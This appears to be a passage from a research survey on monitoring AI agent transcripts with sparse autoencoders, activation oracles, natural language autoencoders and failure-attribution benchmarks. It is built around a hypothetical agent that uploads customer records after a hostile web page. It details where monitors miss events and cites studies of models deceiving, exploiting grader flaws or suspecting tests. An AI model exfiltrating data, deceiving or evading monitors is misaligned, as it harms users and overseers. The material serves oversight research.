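Suppose $A$ has an activation of 3 in a turn of four tokens, and the products $\hat{d}_A\cdot g_t$ are 0, 0, 0.8 and 0. Their mean is 0.2, so the edge has a weight of 0.6. If every product were 0.2, the weight would also be 0.6. The graph therefore shows which turn the influence passed through, but not whether it passed through one token or all four. A developer could recover a rough position within the turn by storing the separate products for the strongest edges before averaging them.

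Der and colleagues applied the method to a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, from which the researchers selected a readable part by hand. From the repetitive output, the path led back to a feature for jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), then to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The per-token graph had no feature for jailbreaks, and its path led instead to features such as "JSON" and "chemical compound names". The turn-averaged explanation is easier to believe, but it comes from a single conversation, and the researchers were looking for a coherent path when they chose this one.

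They tested the edges more systematically by adding a small vector in the source feature's direction to every token of its turn, then measuring the change in the target feature. They did this for the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, across 300 conversations and three types of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions. In every graph, at least 95% of the changes had the predicted sign. Edges with larger weights tended to have larger effects, though this correlation was weaker for turn-averaged features than for the other two types, and it fell as conversations got longer. The conversations had two, four or six turns, so the 14-turn example is outside the tested range. Each intervention changed the whole turn at once, so the test supports links between turns but gives no evidence about individual tokens.

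Another experiment had a known right answer. Claude wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, each with its own instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of them. Der and colleagues calculated each paragraph's share of the system prompt's influence on the output, and compared it with the share for a neutral request. The intended paragraph's share rose in all eight cases, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Per-token graphs gave almost the same increases, so averaging made little difference at the paragraph level.

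The increases are small compared with the differences between paragraphs. A multiplication question raised the maths paragraph's share from 6.2% to 7.0%, while the paragraph with the assistant's name had 20.2% under the neutral request. A monitor that picked the paragraph with the largest share would probably have picked the wrong one. The reported increases also don't show whether some other paragraph gained more than the intended one.

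### Document labels and smoother features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run an SAE on each token of a document and keep each feature's highest activation. They can turn each value into a yes-or-no label, so one pass checks the document for tens of thousands of concepts. With these labels, they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. They also traced Tulu-3's habit of ending some answers with "I hope it is correct" to maths examples in its training data.

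A monitor that keeps each feature's maximum activation can store the position of the token where it occurred beside the feature's label, as it can with a probe's maximum score. But taking the maximum makes false positives more likely in long documents, and Jiang and colleagues used only texts of under 2,048 tokens. The maximum also doesn't show whether a feature activated repeatedly. *Latent Terms* (2026), which applies SAEs to search models, got slightly better results by adding up activations, and suggests that the maximum loses evidence from repeated weaker activations.

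Temporal SAEs keep a separate reading for every token but make some features change more slowly. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) set aside 20% of the dictionary for high-level features. During training, a penalty pushes these features to be similar on neighbouring tokens and different on tokens from other texts. The remaining features have no such penalty and can pick up details such as punctuation.

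When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, such as a biology question, a letter by Darwin and an article on *Animal Farm*, different features switched on and off near the joins. A monitor could use these changes to find where an agent switched activities. It could also store the start and end of each active stretch instead of a value for every token. However, some features stayed active in later, unrelated texts, perhaps because the model still carried the earlier context. A feature may therefore switch off well after the activity has ended. The penalty also discourages high-level features from switching on for only a few tokens, so a short command may be easier to find among the unpenalised features.

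The "Cross-Chunk" SAE, one of Wang and colleagues' designs, reads the average of one passage and learns to predict the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document. It was the best at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common, ranking the right one in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a temporal SAE. But an upload that happens once in a run does little to help predict the next passage, so this training does little to make the SAE represent it.

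### Whether every position counts equally

An average gives each token the same weight, but some parts of a text can still influence it more than others. The best evidence comes from search engines, which represent a whole document as one vector, called an embedding, and compare it with the embedding of a query. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) found that eight embedding models gave too much weight to the start of a text. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to compare full texts with their beginnings, middles and ends, and found similarities of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.73. Part of that gap could exist because writers often put the main point first.

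*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (Schuhmacher, Michail et al., 2026) ruled out this explanation by joining Wikipedia articles in every possible order. With three English articles, the average similarity between an article and the whole document was 0.79 when the article came first, 0.51 when it came second and 0.46 when it came third. The embedding model, jina-v3, averages its token vectors, so weighting them equally didn't prevent the bias toward earlier articles. Later articles' vectors also changed more when other articles came before them, which suggests that some of the bias arises before the averaging.

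These results may not apply to turn averages. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight language models for search, with the relevant passage always at the beginning, the middle or the end. Each model favoured the position used in its training, and balanced training reduced the differences between positions by 56% to 87%. Der and colleagues' model was not trained for search, so it could not have learned a position bias in this way.

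The average could still be biased towards some positions in the turn. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token of a turn can affect every vector in the average, while the last token affects only one, so the average should favour early events. But before search training, the left-to-right models in Yu and colleagues' study favoured later text, perhaps because they represented a document by its last token. A developer would have to measure the bias on the model being monitored, for example by placing the same command at different points in a turn and checking whether its feature stays on the list.

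### Choosing a turn, then opening it

Averaged features are most useful for deciding which turns to read closely. In the overnight run, this would take two stages:

1. Encode the average of each of the 2,000 steps and rank the steps by the features of interest, such as those for credentials or file transfers. At 50 features per step, there are 100,000 feature activations to search.
2. Open the 20 highest-ranked steps with a per-token SAE and look for the tokens where related features peak. This adds 500,000 activations, for a total of 600,000, or 1.2% of the original 50 million.

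The developer doesn't need to store every token's vector for the second stage, because the model can recompute the vectors for a chosen step from the saved transcript, though it has to process the earlier text again. With activations the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, the 2,000 averages take up about 16 MB at one layer, compared with 8.2 GB for all the tokens.

Each stage needs an SAE that fits its input. Der and colleagues' turn-averaged SAE had a normalised error of 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single tokens, where an output of all zeros would score 1. The nested SAE handles both, with errors of 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on single tokens. Its features also have the same numbers in both stages, so a reviewer could find a feature in a turn's average and then look for it on the turn's tokens. The training data must also cover every kind of turn. At one layer, an SAE trained only on assistant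 turns had an error of 0.088 on those turns and 0.272 on user turns. A monitor for agents would therefore need training data that includes tool results, especially because hidden instructions usually arrive in them.

If the first stage leaves the upload's feature off the list for its turn, the second-stage reviewer never opens that turn. Der and colleagues didn't measure how often this would happen. Dividing long turns into chunks of a few hundred tokens would reduce the dilution. The developer could also apply the per-token SAE during the original run and save the 128 highest feature activations in each step. Storing the feature number, strength and token position in two bytes each would take 768 bytes per step, or about 1.5 MB for the whole run. A step could then make the shortlist because of either its average or a strong activation on a single token, and in the second case the reviewer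 would already have a position to check.

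## Describing activations in words

An SAE can describe a step of the overnight run only with the features in its dictionary, and there may be no feature for "uploads the archive it packed one step earlier". Two newer methods use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. These descriptions can reveal information that isn't in the transcript, but they also contain made-up details, including some about what happened earlier in the text.

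### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs from copies of the models they wanted to read. Using one takes four steps:

1. Run the monitored model on a text and save its activations at one layer for $K$ tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is the assistant sending a file?"
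3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i'=h_i+\|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The scaling in step 3 gives the added vector the same magnitude as the one already there, so the later layers receive values in their usual range. The training data had about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it received. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about properties such as sentiment, and 64,000 were questions about instructions in a system prompt.

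Much of the evidence about oracles comes from a secret-word game. Researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a word such as "moon" without ever writing it, then ask the oracle for the word. Because the secret word isn't in the text, the oracle can't succeed by rebuilding the text from the activations and answering from that, as it could on many other tasks.

### Natural language autoencoders

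To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models, both of which start as copies of the monitored model. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training works as follows:

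1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts that stop at random points and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write such a list from the activation at the stopping point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.
2. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of a new activation $h$, and the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate $\hat{h}$.
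3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with a small error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$, with a penalty for moving too far from its original style.
4. The reconstructor trains on the new descriptions, and the process repeats from step 2.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

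where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. Step 1 alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true, because nothing in the training compares those statements with the text.

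### The chosen token and the text it describes

Suppose the reviewer of the overnight run applies the verbalizer to the last token of the upload command in step 1,451, and the description mentions a file transfer and a hostile web page. She knows which token the activation came from because she chose it, but she can't reliably tell from the description which step the web page came from. Attention may have carried information about the page forward from step 1,200, or the agent may never have opened such a page.

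Descriptions can also refer to text the model hasn't written yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end that line. A reviewer who assumed every mention referred to earlier text would search the wrong part of the transcript.

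Comparing descriptions from different tokens can show when something begins. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with the answer 491, but a rigged tool returned 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception at the token where it gave the answer, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive. This conclusion relies partly on the lack of any reference to deception in the earlier descriptions, which is weak evidence because even a good description loses some of the information in the activation.

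### True themes and false details

To study invented details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out the claims in each description that could be checked against the text, and to judge how specific each claim was and whether it was true. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which fits the subject but isn't in the passage.

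They also described the last 10 tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In another test, they deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse by a larger amount on average, but the results varied too much to be a good check on a single claim.

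In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to check descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The judge compared each claim with the text that came before the activation. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, and these claims took up more than half of the tokens in the descriptions. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

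A judge given only one of these same descriptions could pick the true next 32 tokens from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

The two papers disagree about how training affects the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant, while Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that it rose as reconstruction improved. The results may differ because the models were different, or because Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text merely didn't confirm, which could include sensible predictions about the next words. Neither result suggests that an autoencoder with a higher FVE will make fewer false claims.

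Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective should lead us to expect this. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can also contain that information. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king may still help the reconstructor because it points to Korean history. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audits 1,517 claims from one of the released autoencoders, focuses on false statements that the reconstruction depends on.

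*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a scoring method based on reconstruction error can match descriptions to activations and tell true descriptions from false ones. The method matched a description to the right activation among 40 in 95% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance. But when choosing between the true description and a fluent version with one, two or four false claims, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time. A false version increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of a different activation.

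The increase is so small partly because the false claim moves the reconstruction almost at right angles to its existing error. If a reconstruction is 30 units from the target and moves 2 units sideways, its new distance is $\sqrt{30^2+2^2}\approx 30.07$. Replacing "the agent sent the file" with "the agent deleted the file" would barely change the error if it moved the reconstruction in the same way.

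Training can make the descriptions more accurate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The share of true claims rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. But when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which reduces errors but gives a reviewer less to search for.

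### One token, a short span or the whole text

An oracle can read one activation or many, so a reviewer could try to find an event by asking the same question about different parts of the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues compared the whole sequence of activations with a single token chosen for each task, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The whole sequence worked better on every test except the secret-word game, where the single token was noticeably better. On a model that had learned the user's gender but would not reveal it, accuracy was 97.0% with the whole sequence and 99.5% with the last 10 tokens.

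Changing the span therefore changes both which text the oracle covers and how well it works. If the oracle recovers a secret from one token but not from the whole sequence, the longer span still contains the secret. The oracle may also recover a secret only from the longer span, which may let it rebuild more of the text.

This makes repeated halving a poor way to find the upload. Narrowing 2,000 steps to one would take 11 answers, and if each had an independent 80% chance of being right, all 11 would be right only 9% of the time. The first questions would also cover hundreds of thousands of activations, while most training examples had at most 50. Since attention copies information forward, the oracle might also truthfully answer "yes" for a stretch after the upload.

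Keeping the span at a fixed length and asking the same question at each step is safer, because the reviewer can then compare the answers with those from harmless steps of the same kind. In an informal test, Karvonen and colleagues asked an oracle about individual tokens in a model's account of the film *Her*. The account contained 14 details, three of them false. The oracle flagged three details, and two of those were false. Asking the original model follow-up questions worked about as well, but a single example can't show which method is better.

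The best number of neighbouring activations to average depends on how widely the information is spread. Bazzani and Mossing applied autoencoders to averages of up to 256 activations. In the secret-word game, descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere, so recovery fell steadily as more activations were averaged. They also tested cases in which a model invented a fact after a tool failed. Descriptions were about equally likely to mention the invention at any token in the invented passage. Averaging more activations helped in these cases, probably because it removed unrelated details, until the average included activations from outside the passage.

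Some new designs make the source of a description harder to locate. One of Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoders receives activations from 28 layers at the chosen token, plus an attention-weighted average of all earlier activations at one layer. This improved results on one of their tests, which involved determining when a book was written. But a claim in the autoencoder's description may come from any of the earlier activations in that average, so knowing the chosen token reveals less about where the information was.

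A reviewer also has to choose the layer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named the secret word 6% of the time from a layer halfway through the model and 41% of the time from one three-quarters through. For Gemma-2-9B, a layer a quarter of the way through was best. Failing to find something at one layer is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the token.

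### Blind spots for particular concepts

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle read a fine-tuned model worse after training on that model's own activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, trained an oracle on each copy, and compared these oracles with one trained on the original model. The table gives the results for the copies that were trained only on the secret-word game and gave helpful hints.

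| Oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on a model that hid "leaf" gave "leaf" a lower probability than it gave most other words. When a new model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle still had trouble with "leaf" but could name "moon", and the "moon" oracle showed the reverse pattern.

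The information had reached the oracle, because a linear probe on its late activations could still identify the hidden word far above chance. Removing the fine-tuning from six of the oracle's middle layers restored more of the word's probability than removing it from other ranges of layers. A plausible explanation is that the oracle saw traces of "leaf" throughout its training, whatever the question was, and learned to ignore them.

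An oracle with such a blind spot could return "nothing unusual" at every token of a run, so trying more tokens wouldn't help. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one base model and five words, and the gap was much smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret. Still, a developer can reduce the risk by using an oracle trained on the original model and by checking that it reports known examples of the behaviour they want to detect.

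The experiment also included a case where the information had no specific location. Probes could identify the word a model was hiding even from its answers to unrelated questions. A trait that fine-tuning has spread through all of a model's activations may be readable at every token, so finding it at step 1,451 doesn't distinguish that step from the others.

### Confidence in an oracle's answer

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when uncertain. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of assigning confidence to an answer, using the secret-word game with 20 possible words, four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

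| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

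The written number is useless. One oracle wrote "100" for nearly every sample, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. Agreement among repeated answers is much better, and ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty. (The figures in the table use the standard sampling temperature of 1.)

Scoring a fixed list of answers works best because generic words can't take probability away from the right answer. Most wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" and "password" rather than other secret words. In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle ranked the right word first when it had to choose from the list.

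A reviewer could look for the upload by using the same list of candidates at every step, such as "editing code", "running tests" and "sending data outside", and then plotting the score for "sending data outside" over the run. The secret-word test doesn't show how well this would work, because the right answer was always on the list. Most steps in a real run contain nothing of interest, so the list would need an option such as "none of these", and the developer would have to measure how often the oracle picks it correctly.

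### Reading ten steps of the overnight run

A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing all million tokens of the overnight run would therefore produce 500 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. So suppose another monitor has already narrowed the search to steps 1,446 to 1,455. The reviewer could then proceed as follows:

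1. Choose the last five tokens of each command, for a total of 50. Their descriptions come to 25,000 tokens, compared with 2.5 million for every token in the ten steps.
2. Describe each activation without asking a question, so that the wording of a question can't suggest the answer.
3. Keep the claims that appear in at least three of the five descriptions for a command.
4. Check each remaining claim against the transcript, including the earlier steps.

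For step 1,451, the results might look like this:

| Claim | Descriptions | What the transcript shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is sending a file to an outside server | 5 of 5 | The command does this | Report step 1,451 |
| The file contains customer records | 4 of 5 | The agent packed them in step 1,450 | Report step 1,450 as well |
| The user asked for a backup | 3 of 5 | No such request | Reject |
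| The server belongs to a named hosting company | 1 of 5 | A different company | Already dropped in step 3 |
| The agent expects no one to check | 3 of 5 | Neither confirms nor refutes it | Keep as a question to investigate |

Repetition alone would have let the false backup request through. Imagine that 25% of all claims are true, and that 60% of true claims recur but only 20% of false ones do. Among the recurring claims, the true ones make up

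$$\frac{0.25\times 0.6}{0.25\times 0.6+0.75\times 0.2}=50\%.$$

The share of true claims doubles among those that recur, but half of the recurring claims are still false. Neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so they can lead the verbalizer to repeat a mistake.

The repetition rule also makes brief signals harder to locate. In the 491 example, references to deception appeared at the answer but not at the tokens before it, so requiring earlier mentions would have discarded them. Sampling several descriptions of the same activation would help the reviewer distinguish a brief signal from a random invention, but it wouldn't expose a mistake the verbalizer makes every time.

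Checking a description against the transcript works best for claims that could most easily be found from the transcript alone. A language model could have found the upload by reading the command, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on all of their basic tests. Descriptions add most when they concern something the monitored model didn't write, such as whether it expected to be caught, but the transcript can't confirm those claims.

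An intervention can sometimes test these descriptions. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt contained a rule that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the model's activation at the last character of the rule and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference between them to the model's activation at that token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The result is evidence that information about the reward at that token can affect the answer, although it depended heavily on small details of the prompt.

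### What sampled tokens miss

If a reviewer describes every $k$-th token from a random starting point, the chance of describing at least one token in an event of $L$ tokens is $L/k$, or 1 if $L$ is at least $k$. For a 50-token upload command, the chance is 10% when describing every 500th token and 50% when describing every 100th. Describing every 50th token guarantees a hit, but the whole run then needs 20,000 descriptions, which together are ten times as long as the transcript.

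Describing a random sample of tokens can miss what a monitor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned such a suspicion. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, this method found suspicion less often than a judge did by reading what the model wrote. The written remarks took up only a small part of responses that ran to thousands of tokens. If a remark takes up 40 of 4,000 tokens, 50 random tokens include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. Even the tokens right next to a remark gave descriptions that didn't mention it. Taking more samples also creates more chances for a false alarm, as does taking the maximum of a probe's scores over more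 tokens.

Regular spacing causes another problem when the transcript has a regular structure. If every step has exactly 500 tokens and the reviewer samples every 500th token, she reads the same part of each step. She might see only the tool's output and never the agent's commands. Choosing a random token within each step avoids this, but it still misses most short events.

Choosing tokens by their role is often better. In the secret-word game, the start of the assistant's turn was the best place to look. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known flaws in its grading system and found that mentions of those flaws were most common at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. For the overnight run, describing the start of each turn and the end of each command would take 4,000 descriptions, or about 2 million tokens. Averaging the activations over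 consecutive 256-token windows would take about as many descriptions and leave no gaps, but a short command would make up only a fifth of its window.

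## Finding the step in a full transcript

The text of the overnight run is only about 4 MB, so the developer can keep all of it and ask a language model which step went wrong. A model that reads the full text loses nothing to compression, and its accuracy is a baseline for monitors that see less.

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary failures, such as a wrong answer or a patch that doesn't fix the bug. Researchers call the task of finding where such a run went wrong "failure attribution". Whoever or whatever reads the transcript is usually told that the run failed and only has to say where, so the scores measure localisation, not detection.

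### Three ways to read a failed run

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task along with a dataset called Who&When. It has 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. They compared three procedures:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
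- Step by step: the model reads the log one step at a time and says after each step whether the decisive error has happened. It stops at the first "yes".
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

The best result for naming the agent was 53.5%, and the best for naming the step was 14.2%. Some combinations did worse than random guessing. Naming the agent is easier partly because one agent can act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can name the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent.

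A rule that ignores the content of the log can exceed 14.2% accuracy. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) reports that always choosing the longest step was right in 18.2% of the 126 runs from automatically generated systems, which average 8.7 steps, and in 19.0% of the 58 runs from hand-built systems, which average 51.6 steps.

Newer models and methods do better, at least on the short runs. *ReCast* (2026) tested the step-by-step procedure with GPT-5.6 Luna. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between decisions, messages and tool outputs to separate the source of an error from the steps that passed it on. *DAAF* (2026) locates the failing step before looking for the part of the agent system that a developer should edit.

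| Method | Right step, automatically generated systems | Right step, hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Longest step, no model | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 without extra structure | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| *FALAT*, best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| *DAAF* | 48.0% | 25.9% |

On the longer runs, the two models without extra structure only match the longest-step rule. FALAT beats that rule by about ten percentage points, or roughly six of the 58 runs, so it's hard to say how much better FALAT really is.

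### What the log has to contain

Even an unshortened transcript can lack information a reader needs. The Who&When dataset records what each agent wrote but not all of the input it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that for at least 21% of the dataset's failures, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log.

Chen and colleagues built a replacement, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Its logs include each agent's prompt, the messages it received, its tool results and the design of the system. Among methods that only read the log, the best was an agent that could choose which steps to open. It identified the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, step accuracy fell to 17%.

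The same gap would matter in the overnight run. If the log contains the upload command but not the web page the agent read at step 1,200, no reader can trace the upload to that page.

The reader also had the correct answer to the task when it reached 30.3% step accuracy. Without the answer, its step accuracy was 26.1%. A monitor looking for harmful actions rarely has a comparable reference answer.

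An outline of the run is a poor substitute for its text. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 runs from the TRAIL dataset. GPT-4o never chose the exact step that was labelled, but it chose a step within two of it in 18% of runs. Always choosing a middle step was right in 10% of the web-research runs and 3% of the coding runs.

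In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), models have to find every error in a run rather than a single decisive one. Experts marked 841 errors in 148 runs, giving each a location and a category. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a location accuracy of 54.6% on web research and 23.8% on coding. When it also had to give the right category, its scores fell to 18.3% and 5.0%. About 29% of the recorded operations contained at least one error, so naming a faulty one is easier here than finding the single decisive step in Who&When. Three of the eight models couldn't process the coding runs because the logs average more than 600,000 tokens.

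### Runs of 150 steps

Most of these runs are far shorter than an overnight coding job. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures, averaging 156 steps. The label on each one marks the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. In the median run, 48 more steps follow the labeled step.

All six methods used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reader. In a run of average length, a random guess would pick the exact step about 0.6% of the time and a step within five of it about 7% of the time.

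| Method | Exact step | Within five steps | Responsible role |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 7.6% | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| Step by step | 5.3% | 16.9% | 22.2% |
| Binary search | 3.4% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| FALAT | 2.8% | 12.5% | 19.0% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 37.4% | 51.1% |

ECHO has several model "analysts" vote on the answer. RCTA, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues designed, goes through the log in segments and collects candidate steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with any instructions the acting agent received from another agent. Finally, it compares these to check whether the mistake was already in the instructions or arose when the agent carried them out.

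FALAT's result is surprising, given how well it did on Who&When. The choice of reader doesn't explain it, because with the same reader all five earlier methods scored between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When. Length may be only part of the explanation, since the two datasets also differ in their tasks and kinds of agent. As a baseline for the role scores, always naming the most common culprit in each of the five sources would be right 40.3% of the time, which beats every method except RCTA.

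People also struggle with this task. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. If annotators work independently and each finds the final label with probability $a$, they agree at least $a^2$ of the time, so $a$ is at most about 63%. This rough estimate suggests that a careful person would still do much better than 24.1%.

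*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found a similar pattern in agreement among three annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. Coding is also a different kind of task, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as the failing step. In one run from LongRCA Bench, a travel agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. Later steps planned around the wrong total, checked the budget and corrected an unrelated sum, but didn't correct the hotel cost. A reader who blames the budget check has found a real mistake, but the label is on the step that first recorded the prices.

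*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that in many of its wrong answers, GPT-5.1 named a later check or the submission of the final answer instead of the step where the same chain of errors began. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this by allowing several failure-inducing steps per run. Exact-step accuracy counts a late step on the right chain as just as wrong as an unrelated step, but a reviewer would probably prefer the late step because she can follow the chain backwards from it.

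### High scores without comparing steps

Labelling natural failures is slow, so some researchers create failures with a known location. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, replays a successful run exactly up to some step, introduces an error there and lets the agent continue. This method produced 12,326 failed runs.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the introduced errors can be easy to spot from their wording alone. They trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step separately, so it can't check a claim against anything earlier in the run. It picked the right step in all 311 runs of a text-game agent and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another agent. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, picked the right step in 58.8% of the text-game runs.

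The text-game runs contained a second clue to where the error was. In 310 of the 311, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the faulty step, so a program could find the error by picking the last step that contained any reasoning. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, those models lost 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most nine.

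The methods rank differently on natural failures. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes introduced and natural errors, a similar one-turn classifier found 65.7% of the introduced errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the introduced errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Both scored 50.3% overall because the benchmark happened to contain about twice as many introduced errors as natural ones. With only 55 natural failures, the individual figures are rough, but the 34.5-point gap between the two methods is probably too large to be chance. A developer who wants a monitor for real runs should give more weight to the natural failures.

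### How length affects reading

In TRAIL, location accuracy had a correlation of -0.38 with input length. Longer runs also tend to involve harder tasks, so either length or difficulty could explain the lower accuracy. Separating the two requires an experiment that keeps the task the same and changes only the amount of text around it.

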